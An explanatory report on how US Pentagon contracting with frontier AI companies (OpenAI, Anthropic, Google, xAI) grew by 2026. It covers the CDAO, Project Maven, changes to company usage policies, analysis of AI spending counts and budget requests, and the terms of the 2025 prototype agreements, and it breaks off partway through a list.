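# How US defence contracting for frontier AI expanded by 2026

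## How did the US military and AI companies deal with each other before 2025?

Under frontier AI contracts, the US military buys access to the most capable general-purpose AI models and engineering help from the companies that build them. The four most important companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The Pentagon signed agreements with all four in mid-2025, and within a year the military was running commercial models on classified networks and using them in wartime. The military's relationship with AI companies began in 2017 with a project to analyse drone footage, and for several years afterwards some of the four refused much military work under their own rules.

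A model counts as frontier AI only while it is among the most capable of its time, and the term also covers the companies that build such models. Journalists and officials often use "frontier AI" and "foundation model" interchangeably, as in the Pentagon technology news site DefenseScoop's article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Strictly, a foundation model is any model trained on a very large body of data so that it can do many kinds of task, and most foundation models are well behind the frontier. The AI that the military bought before about 2023 was mostly narrower still. One program, for example, spotted vehicles in video, and another predicted when an engine would fail. A frontier model can summarise an intelligence report, write software and draft a plan without being rebuilt for each job, so a whole department can use a single product.

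### The department and its AI office

The buyer, the Department of Defense, is also called the "Department of War". *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 5 September 2025, lets officials use that name as a "secondary title" in letters, ceremonies and other non-statutory documents. The legal name stays the same until Congress changes it, so contracts and statements from after that date may use either name. "Pentagon", the name of the headquarters building, refers to the department under both names.

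The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has done most of the Pentagon's frontier AI buying. It grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in June 2018 to turn AI research into working tools and to coordinate projects costing more than $15 million a year. The center's early assignments were mostly unrelated to combat. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists predictive maintenance, disaster relief, troop health and business processes.

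In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a successor to open on 1 February 2022. Her two founding memos, the later of them the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), brought four bodies together on different terms:

- The CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center outright.
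- The Defense Digital Service, a small team of software specialists, stayed in being but gained the CDAO as its supervisor.
- The staff of the Chief Data Officer moved across. The officer in charge still had to report through the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer, because a 2019 statute required it.
- The comptroller's data analytics office, known as Advana, came under the CDAO as far as the law then allowed.

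The new office, the CDAO, also inherited the old center's authority to make its own purchases, so its role went beyond policy. It signed the frontier AI agreements in 2025.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office used to report directly to Hicks, the deputy secretary. In August 2025 her successor, Steve Feinberg, put it under the official in charge of research and engineering, a move that the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the force would take the move as a sign that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that it would get technology from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. Military use of commercial models spread much faster after the move than before it, so the office's lower rank did not slow adoption.

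The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It did so because a presidential order that September had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. The office's programmes and partnerships continued, and it had done nearly all its work with frontier AI companies up to that point as the CDAO.

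### What a "$200 million contract" means

Most dollar figures in news stories about these deals are ceilings. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, but it does not commit the government to spending anything. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay, usually through a specific order placed under the contract. The government pays it later, as the supplier delivers.

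A contract's ceiling can be far higher than the amount the government has obligated. Each of the four companies' 2025 agreements was worth "up to" $200 million, and Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* accurately describes its deal as having "a $200 million ceiling". For *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, Poulson looked up OpenAI's agreement in federal procurement records in early 2026 and found that the Pentagon had obligated $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling. A little-noticed OpenAI contract to train staff at Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, had paid the company more, at $3.5 million.

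DefenseScoop described the 2025 deals as indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the Pentagon pays only for the services it orders as its needs change. Poulson classes them as other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. Either way, the ceiling is a poor guide to how much the Pentagon actually spends. DefenseScoop asked soon after the announcement whether the CDAO had ordered anything yet, and an official declined to answer directly.

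A high contract ceiling also does not guarantee a working product. The Army's contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets was worth up to $22 billion. The partnership never produced an effective prototype, and the Army handed the work to another company, Anduril, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

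### Project Maven and the Google protest

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first prominent attempt to involve commercial AI companies in finding targets. It started in 2017 as a pilot officially called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Drones and satellites were collecting far more imagery than analysts could review. Palantir, a data-analysis company, worked with Google and others on computer vision software to pick out people and objects of interest in the imagery.

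Google's part in the project became public in early 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and commit the company never to build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned in protest. Google said that the software only flagged images for a human to review and that the work was for "non-offensive" purposes. This did not satisfy the protesters, because the human reviewing the images might be choosing what to strike.

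The employees got part of what they wanted. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year, and within days Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that violated international norms. But Pichai wrote in the same document that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

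The Pentagon lost one supplier when the protest led Google to leave Maven, but others were willing to do the work, and the project continued. Palantir stayed, and Maven expanded beyond video. Toh and Ayoub report that it came to use phone location data, social media, radar and infrared sensors, and that the military has used its tools to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The project also led to the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software through which the military later used a commercial language model in the war with Iran.

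### The companies loosen their rules

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave the military a new kind of product to want, but OpenAI's usage policy, which set out what customers could and could not do with its models, prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the uses it considered to carry a high risk of physical harm. The policy was stricter towards the armed forces than Google's principles because the ban covered a whole field of activity.

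On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the general ban on military use from its usage policy. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change, which OpenAI had not announced. The new policy still barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm. The change was part of a larger rewrite that OpenAI said was meant to make the page clearer and more readable. When The Intercept pressed the company, a spokesperson, Niko Felix, added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and needed a policy that allowed "the ability to have these discussions". Felix would not say whether the rule against harm ruled out all military use.

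Critics thought OpenAI's edit opened the way to defence contracts. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, argued that the company had replaced a standard based on safety with one based on legality, which much of warfare can meet. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it did not work on weapons "narrowly defined". In line with her forecast, OpenAI and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous military systems, announced in December 2024 that they would use OpenAI's models to help detect and counter hostile drones.

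The old ban's effect is harder to judge, but it probably did more to keep OpenAI from signing military contracts than to keep service members from using ChatGPT. The year before, OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule against the Pentagon. Custom versions of ChatGPT on OpenAI's site suggested service members were already using it for paperwork. Microsoft, a large defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was reselling OpenAI's tools.

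Anthropic sought the same customers but kept its general prohibitions and wrote exceptions into contracts with particular agencies. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from June 2024, the company said that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, uncovering sabotage or covert influence campaigns, and warning of possible military action. Its other restrictions stayed in force, including those on disinformation, the design or use of weapons, censorship and domestic surveillance, according to *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page for customers. The company grants an exception only if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate. This left the decision with the supplier, an arrangement the Pentagon refused to accept in 2026.

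On 7 November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Users would reach Claude through Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's servers, so Anthropic did not have to build its own secure network. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) lists the intended uses as finding patterns in large volumes of data, reviewing documents and helping to prepare operations when time was short. The companies said that officials would keep their decision-making authority, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). The Palantir system was rated Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for cloud systems that hold classified data, so from the start Claude could be used with material that was off limits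 to ordinary commercial chatbots.

Other AI developers were also moving towards defence work by then. Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* notes that Meta had just opened its Llama models to defence users and that OpenAI was seeking closer work with the Pentagon. Google was the last of the large developers to move. On 4 February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, said that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together on national security. Google replaced the fixed prohibitions with a promise of human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

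### Government policy and early use

The government was also pressing for faster adoption. On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI, which told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to make more use of frontier models. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the companies' main point of contact for voluntary safety testing. A companion framework barred the agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising rights such as free speech, or to take humans out of the decisions that inform and carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Other "high-impact" uses required risk assessments and human oversight, though officials could waive some of these requirements. Toh and Ayoub consider the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate from the beginning. Still, the rules put some of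 the limits on military AI into government policy, rather than leaving them all to suppliers' terms.

The military's use of language models lagged well behind the policy and the announcements. In November 2023 Hicks said that most commercial offerings were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a CDAO task force spent much of the following year studying where language models might be useful and what could go wrong. In June 2024 the Air Force gave staff a chatbot called NIPRGPT on its unclassified network and described it as an experiment. The main exception was Claude, which had been on Palantir's classified system for only weeks by the end of 2024. In December 2024 the Pentagon closed the task force and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit meant to get models into command and control, intelligence, weapons development and office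 work. The cell had about $100 million for pilots over two budget years, in a department spending more than $800 billion a year.

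## How much did US defence spending on AI grow?

US defence spending on AI grew quickly between 2022 and 2026. In the two and a half years to March 2026, federal agencies committed money to new AI contracts at roughly seven to twelve times the earlier monthly rate, according to the main public count. Most of those contracts were the Pentagon's. News stories and budget documents often give far larger sums, but these overstate the growth because they include contract ceilings and funding requests that Congress has not granted.

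No single budget line covers all Pentagon spending on AI. Toh and Ayoub point out that AI is now a component of many weapons, intelligence systems and office tools, so its cost is hard to separate from theirs. Agencies with intelligence missions may also keep some or all of their AI spending classified. Researchers have to rely on contract records or budget requests, which give very different totals.

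### The Brookings count

Denford, Dawson and Desouza counted federal AI contracts in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They included every new contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description, using data from Leadership Connect, a company that collects federal contract records. Their research group had run the same search for reports in 2022 and 2024.

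| Batch | Contracts signed | Number of new contracts | Obligations | Potential value | Pentagon share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

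The Pentagon's contracts in the 2026 batch had a potential value (the sum of their ceilings) of $90.7 billion. Denford and colleagues write that all other agencies "effectively became a rounding error". The Department of Health and Human Services, which had the second-largest number of contracts, had $138 million in potential value.

The 98.9% is the Pentagon's share of what agencies might spend. Its share of the money committed may well be lower, as it was in the 2024 figures. TIME reported that the Pentagon had obligated $557 million, or 83% of the $675 million total, while its share of potential value was 95%.

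### How fast did obligations grow?

Average monthly obligations rose about sevenfold, from about $34 million in the 2024 batch of contracts to $240 million in the 2026 batch. The published totals rose almost elevenfold, partly because the 2026 batch covers about 30 months of contracts and the 2024 batch only 20.

That calculation assumes that each total covers only new contracts, and the 2024 total almost certainly does not. The earlier report, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), lists 657 contracts for the Pentagon alone, although the whole government had signed only 489 new ones, so the 657 must include contracts from the 2022 batch. The dollar figures fit the same explanation. Subtracting the old $261 million from $675 million leaves $414 million, which is close to the $383 million in new obligations that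 the report lists for the two biggest industry categories.

The 2026 total, by contrast, seems to cover new contracts only. The Pentagon's 1,319 contracts fit within the 1,743, and the value of NASA's contracts fell from $47 million to $45 million, which would be strange in a running total. A fair comparison is therefore between monthly rates, which rose almost twelvefold, from about $21 million ($414 million over 20 months) to $240 million.

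The period covered by the 2024 batch is uncertain. Larson and colleagues described it as a single year ending in August 2023, while Denford and colleagues later put its start in January 2022. If it covered one year, the monthly rate was about $35 million and the rise was again sevenfold. A reasonable range for the growth in this dataset is therefore sevenfold to twelvefold.

Several of the percentages that Denford and colleagues published do not follow from their own dollar figures:

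- They give the growth in the Pentagon's potential value from 2024 to 2026 as 1,605%. A rise from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000%.
- For the previous interval, from $269 million to $4.3 billion, they give 1,568%. The correct figure is about 1,500%, as Larson and colleagues had it.
- They put the growth for Health and Human Services at 448%. A rise from $27 million to $138 million is 411%.

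These slips do not change the overall picture, but the breakdown by industry has a more serious problem. Denford and colleagues write that professional services and information services make up 98% of federal AI spending, but their dollar amounts for those categories come from the 2024 report. The obligations in those figures total $383 million, about 5% of the $7.2 billion in the new batch. The 98% therefore describes contracts signed by September 2023 and doesn't show what kind of work agencies have bought since.

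The baseline has also changed. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the group's original 2022 report, counted 663 contracts and over $1 billion of spending in professional services alone. The later reports use a baseline of 472 contracts with a potential value of $355 million. Measured from that baseline, potential value rose thirteenfold by the 2024 report. If the original figure was closer to the truth, it rose less than fivefold.

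### What a keyword search includes and misses

A search for "AI" can return contracts that are not for artificial intelligence. In the 2022 report, the three companies with more than five contracts each were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. AI Solutions had 56 contracts with NASA and 10 with the Pentagon. Some of these may have matched only because of the supplier's name. Such errors probably matter most in the earliest batch, where the sums were small and a few companies held many of the contracts.

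The search also counts the full value of any contract that mentions AI, even if AI is a minor part of the work. But it misses AI work that officials described in other words, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision". For example, Palantir had worked on Project Maven since 2017, yet Larson and colleagues found no Palantir contract in the batch for those years. Palantir was the top supplier in the next batch.

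Judging by a rival count, labelling may explain part of the growth. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by GovWin IQ, a market research service for government contractors, put federal AI obligations at $5.6 billion for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, with growth of only 6% over the three years. That total averages about $156 million a month, several times the Brookings rate for an overlapping period. The latest Brookings rate, $240 million a month, is about 50% higher than the GovWin IQ average.

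The two counts cover different months, and the boom in commercial models came mostly after the period GovWin IQ covered. But if agencies were already spending $5.6 billion on AI, the Brookings search was missing most of it. Officials had good reason to use the term more often after ChatGPT's release, and each contract they relabelled would look like new spending in a keyword count. Actual spending on AI almost certainly rose after 2023, though perhaps less than sevenfold.

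### How large ceilings shape the total

The potential value of contracts has grown much faster than the amount agencies have committed to spend. Agencies had obligated 74% of the potential value of contracts in the 2022 batch. The share was about 10% for contracts that were new in the 2024 batch and 8% in the 2026 batch.

The 2024 batch shows how this happens. Larson and colleagues found 226 new contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each. Together these account for $4.1 billion of the $4.2 billion rise in potential value. Agencies had not yet obligated any money under them. Larson and colleagues suspected that officials had set each ceiling at the most they were authorized to sign for, but still read the contracts as a sign that the government was moving from experiments to real use. Two years later, Denford and colleagues concluded that the government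 was "still in the experimental phase of AI", which better fits the low share of money committed.

By 2026 some contract ceilings were far larger. On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that lets it and other parts of the Pentagon buy up to $10 billion of the company's commercial software over as long as ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) called the $10 billion the maximum potential value of the contract, "not any specific obligations or commitments". The agreement accounts for 11% of all potential value in the 2026 batch, if the Brookings count includes it.

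The agreement also shows why a ceiling is a poor measure of new spending on AI. The Army merged 75 existing contracts into it, 15 directly with Palantir and 60 related to them, to get volume discounts and stop paying reseller fees. Some of the $10 billion will therefore pay for software the Army was already using. The agreement also covers the Army's software and data needs in general, with AI tools as one part. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over ten years, it would spend $1 billion a year.

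Toh and Ayoub's own estimate has a similar weakness. They calculate that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence could cost more than $75 billion. Their examples include the Palantir agreement, $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project, and the $22 billion ceiling of the Army's failed headset contract with Microsoft.

### The OpenAI award as an example

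Poulson found in early 2026 that the Pentagon had obligated only 1% of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's agreement. It had committed that money, $1,999,998, at signing in June 2025. *HQ08832590012*, the award's entry in the HigherGov contract database, shows that the total was still $2.0 million on 31 March 2026, more than nine months after the work began. By then, the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

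The same entry reprints the Pentagon's announcement, including the $200 million figure, but its field for the award's potential value lists only $1,999,999, one hundredth of the announced ceiling. Contract databases can therefore understate ceilings as well as overstate likely spending, and the Brookings total for potential value may contain errors in both directions.

Even the full $200 million ceiling is small beside OpenAI's other income. OpenAI had recently reported annualised revenue of $10 billion when the Pentagon signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The ceiling then equalled about a week of revenue. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*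 (December 2026). At that rate, $200 million was a day and a half of revenue, and the $2 million that the Pentagon had obligated by March was about 20 minutes of revenue.

The four agreements together are worth at most $800 million, and they will reach that total only if the CDAO uses every option. OpenAI has had other military income, including the $3.5 million Cyber Command contract that Poulson found, but nothing in these records comes close to the size of its commercial business.

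### The budget requests for 2026 and 2027

Contracts record what the government has already agreed to buy. Budget requests cover what the Pentagon wants to buy next, and Congress can refuse to fund them. US fiscal years begin on 1 October and are named for the year they end in, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked how much the Pentagon was requesting for AI in total and how that compared with the year before. The two officials who answered did not give a total. A senior official cited $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which the Pentagon was listing as a separate category for the first time, and a Navy official added that AI was spread through many weapon systems.

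Most of the $13.4 billion was for vehicles, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for surface vessels and $210 million for ground vehicles. Underwater systems received $734 million, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*; the official transcript misprints this as $7.34 million. Software that lets the systems operate together accounted for $1.2 billion, or 9%. The category combined existing programmes, and Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced the money to 348 budget lines. Toh and Ayoub note that the $13.4 billion includes much that is not AI and leaves out other uses of AI, such as predicting when equipment will need repair.

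The fiscal 2027 request, published in April 2026, was much bigger and did include lines for AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) groups four of them under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

| Request | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against them, logistics and training |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Mainly government-owned computing centres for AI, in the US and abroad |
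| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Details classified |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The $46 billion would have far exceeded the model contracts. It is more than six times the total that Denford and colleagues found federal agencies had obligated for AI in 30 months. The Pentagon argued that it was wasteful for its offices to buy small clusters of AI chips separately, and that it should own a shared system. It wanted large computing centres, sites next to regional military headquarters, and computing units in containers that troops could take into the field. Much of the money would go to suppliers of chips, buildings and power. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gives a broader total of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which includes the $46 billion and systems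 such as the Maven Smart System.

Drones had the largest percentage increase. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and integrates unmanned systems, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027. This increase of about 24,000% is partly due to regrouping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the new figure combined "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. A better comparison includes all drone and counter-drone money in both years. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) puts the fiscal 2026 request at $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $20.6 billion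 for other autonomous systems, a total about four and a half times the fiscal 2026 request. Only $4.5 billion of the Drone Dominance money was for the software and controls that let drones work together.

The Pentagon requested nearly all of this money through reconciliation, an unusual route that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority. The four lines in the table were part of a $350 billion request that Congress would have to pass this way. The autonomous warfare group had only $1 billion in the regular budget. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation money gave the Pentagon more choice over when to commit it and suited fast-changing technology. But by April the chances of such a bill passing were already poor, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), because the Republicans could lose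 a chamber of Congress in that autumn's elections.

By November the $350 billion plan had little support left. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). In its defence spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, assigns $9.4 billion of that to Golden Dome. Even if all the rest had gone to the four lines in the table, it would have covered less than 60% of the $102.5 billion requested. The committee favoured drones, but it argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress depended on steady annual increases and that "one-time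 infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. The fiscal 2027 figures therefore show what the Pentagon wanted, and most of the AI money in them may never arrive.

### Who received most of the money?

Integrators and established defence contractors hold most of the value in federal AI contracts. An integrator combines software, data and equipment from several suppliers into a system that an agency can use. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as dominating total contract value. None of them is a frontier AI company. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and the last three mainly sell technology services and consulting. Many smaller firms also hold contracts, and 87% of suppliers have only one or two.

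The four frontier AI companies' combined ceiling of $800 million is less than 1% of the $91.8 billion. The gap may be wider in money actually committed, because the two OpenAI contracts with known sums total $5.5 million, compared with $7.2 billion in obligations across the government. Toh and Ayoub also found that Palantir and Anduril had increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

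Direct contracts leave out some of the frontier companies' defence income. The military used Claude through Palantir's software and Amazon's servers, and contract totals count the whole sum under the company that signed, even if it pays part of it to suppliers. Google also earns defence money from cloud computing, which may not be counted as "AI". But Palantir's contracts also pay for its own software and engineers, so payments passed on to model developers are unlikely to close a gap this large.

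## What did the AI companies agree to in their Pentagon contracts?

In mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each agreed to build prototype AI tools for the Pentagon, give it access to their best models and advise it on how to use them. The agreements were small compared with other federal AI spending, but they required much closer cooperation than an ordinary software sale. The companies agreed to brief officials on future models, forecast the dangers those models might bring and take part in simulations with Pentagon staff. In February 2026 a change to OpenAI's agreement allowed its engineers to work inside military commands. The public learned little of this until September 2026, partly because the Pentagon had used a type of contract that leaves few public records.

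### How an other transaction agreement works

Ordinary contracts rely on standard terms in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. In an other transaction agreement, the Pentagon and the company write their own terms, starting from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's spending auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). This flexibility may attract companies that rarely sell to the government. Such companies had told GAO they worried about intellectual property, slow awards and having to set up a special accounting system.

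The Pentagon described OpenAI's award as a "prototype, other transaction agreement" in its announcement, which HigherGov reprints, so DefenseScoop was probably wrong to call it an indefinite-quantity contract.

The legal basis is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which authorizes the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects. Its broad definition of a prototype includes new hardware, a business process, a demonstration of operational usefulness, or a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A company can therefore qualify by adapting an existing chatbot to a military task.

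Before signing, the Pentagon must meet one of four conditions. The simplest for an AI company is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" participates significantly in the work. GAO describes these as entities that do not typically do business with the federal government, but the category is loose enough to include Microsoft, which GAO lists with $1.7 billion in such agreements from 2021 to 2024. HigherGov's entry for the OpenAI award records significant nontraditional participation. The other three conditions cover projects run entirely by small or nontraditional firms, projects that get at least a third of their money from outside the federal government, and exceptional circumstances that a senior official certifies.

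The size of the project determines who must approve it. If the Pentagon expects to spend between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the project meets the legal conditions and that this type of agreement is essential to its success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must decide, and the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress 30 days ahead. The four AI awards fell in the lower band because they were made separately, at $200 million each, rather than as a single $800 million project.

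During the prototype phase, the company works through a list of deliverables, which may include reports, briefings and training as well as software. The two sides can revise the list through numbered modifications. The best known is "P00003", which its number suggests is the third modification to OpenAI's agreement. Modifications can change an agreement substantially. An amendment of 27 February 2026 gave OpenAI permission to run on classified networks, and Google told Bloomberg Government that its classified deal that April was also a change to its Pentagon contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

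The law lets the Pentagon give a company a follow-on production contract without inviting rival bids if the company won the prototype work through competition and completed it successfully. The Pentagon decides whether the prototype succeeded, and it need not have told the original bidders that a production contract might follow. The winner of a small early competition can therefore get a much larger order.

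For production costing more than $100 million, a senior official must find that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives and tell the defence committees at that point. The under secretary for research and engineering, who has overseen the CDAO since August 2025, is one of the officials who can make this finding.

An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop in June 2025 that the company's prototype project was structured to lead to a possible production agreement (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). The Pentagon allowed wider use before the production stage. HigherGov still listed OpenAI's agreement as a prototype on 31 March 2026, a month after the company had agreed to deployment on classified networks.

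### What the public cannot see

Because the two sides write their own terms, outsiders cannot work out what an agreement requires from the published rulebook and need the document itself. Spending is also harder to follow. The government does not have to list these agreements on USASpending.gov, its main public site for tracking federal awards, Poulson notes. A second government database did list them, and for years anyone could search it anonymously. In late February 2026, its main page began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, which requires an account. The old database's automated data feed still worked when Poulson wrote, but few members of the public would know how to use it.

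GAO warns that these agreements can also weaken the government's oversight of companies' costs. Of the 18 weapon systems it examined, 10 had started with a prototype agreement of this kind but planned to use standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts gave them a better view of costs and reduced the risk of overpaying.

An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examine the company's records. The requirement does not cover a company that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement giving the government audit rights. The contracting office can also waive the requirement if it first explains its reasons to Congress. The right to examine records expires three years after the final payment.

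The Pentagon's choice of other transaction agreements for AI fit its general policy. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made them the default for software programmes under one of the Pentagon's main buying procedures, and in April Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer them. The Pentagon had already committed more than $18 billion through such agreements in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016. Yet GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many of its prototypes had led to production, because it had no system for tracking the standard contracts that followed them. The Pentagon agreed to start tracking those contracts.

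### The June and July 2025 awards

OpenAI received the first award, on 16 June 2025. The Pentagon announced that the company would develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", its terms for military operations and office work. OpenAI emphasised health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing, and cyber defence in its announcement, while an unnamed CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the office needed OpenAI's talent to increase "Joint Force lethality" as well as efficiency.

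The companies had not yet settled what to build. OpenAI's spokesperson said the applications were still to be determined and could involve any of the company's services, as long as they followed its usage policy, which then prohibited developing or using weapons.

OpenAI used the award to launch "OpenAI for Government", which also absorbed its existing work with NASA, the Treasury, the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The Washington Times reported that the initiative would offer the government custom models for national security and insight into the company's plans. Both offers resemble provisions in the contract papers that became public a year later. A few days before the award, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, joined a new Army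 Reserve unit for technology executives.

On 14 July the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same $200 million ceiling. It wanted all four companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out the steps of a task rather than only answering questions. Breaking Defense gave the example of planning a holiday, where a chatbot can suggest an itinerary and an agent can also book the hotel. The CDAO expected the work to give it experience with advanced models and to give the companies a better understanding of national security problems.

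Anthropic said it would find out where AI could help most, build working prototypes on Pentagon data, anticipate how adversaries might use AI and exchange technical insights with the department, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. xAI used its award to launch its own government business, as OpenAI had.

### What the released documents contain

On 8 September 2026 The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an account of more than 400 pages of contract papers. It obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The heavily redacted papers cover the four 2025 agreements and several later amendments. The article dates all four agreements to July 2025, although procurement records show that OpenAI's began in June.

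Each company agreed to provide its best language models and to build prototypes that would give the military an advantage or improve its decisions. Access to a model may not include its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the company did not share its weights. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, said having the weights would let the government do far more with a model. Without them, the government must rely on the supplier for most changes to the model itself.

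All four agreements provide for information to flow in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies:

- datasets for testing how well models perform military tasks
- briefings on its missions and the threats it faces
- its plans and strategies for adopting AI in future

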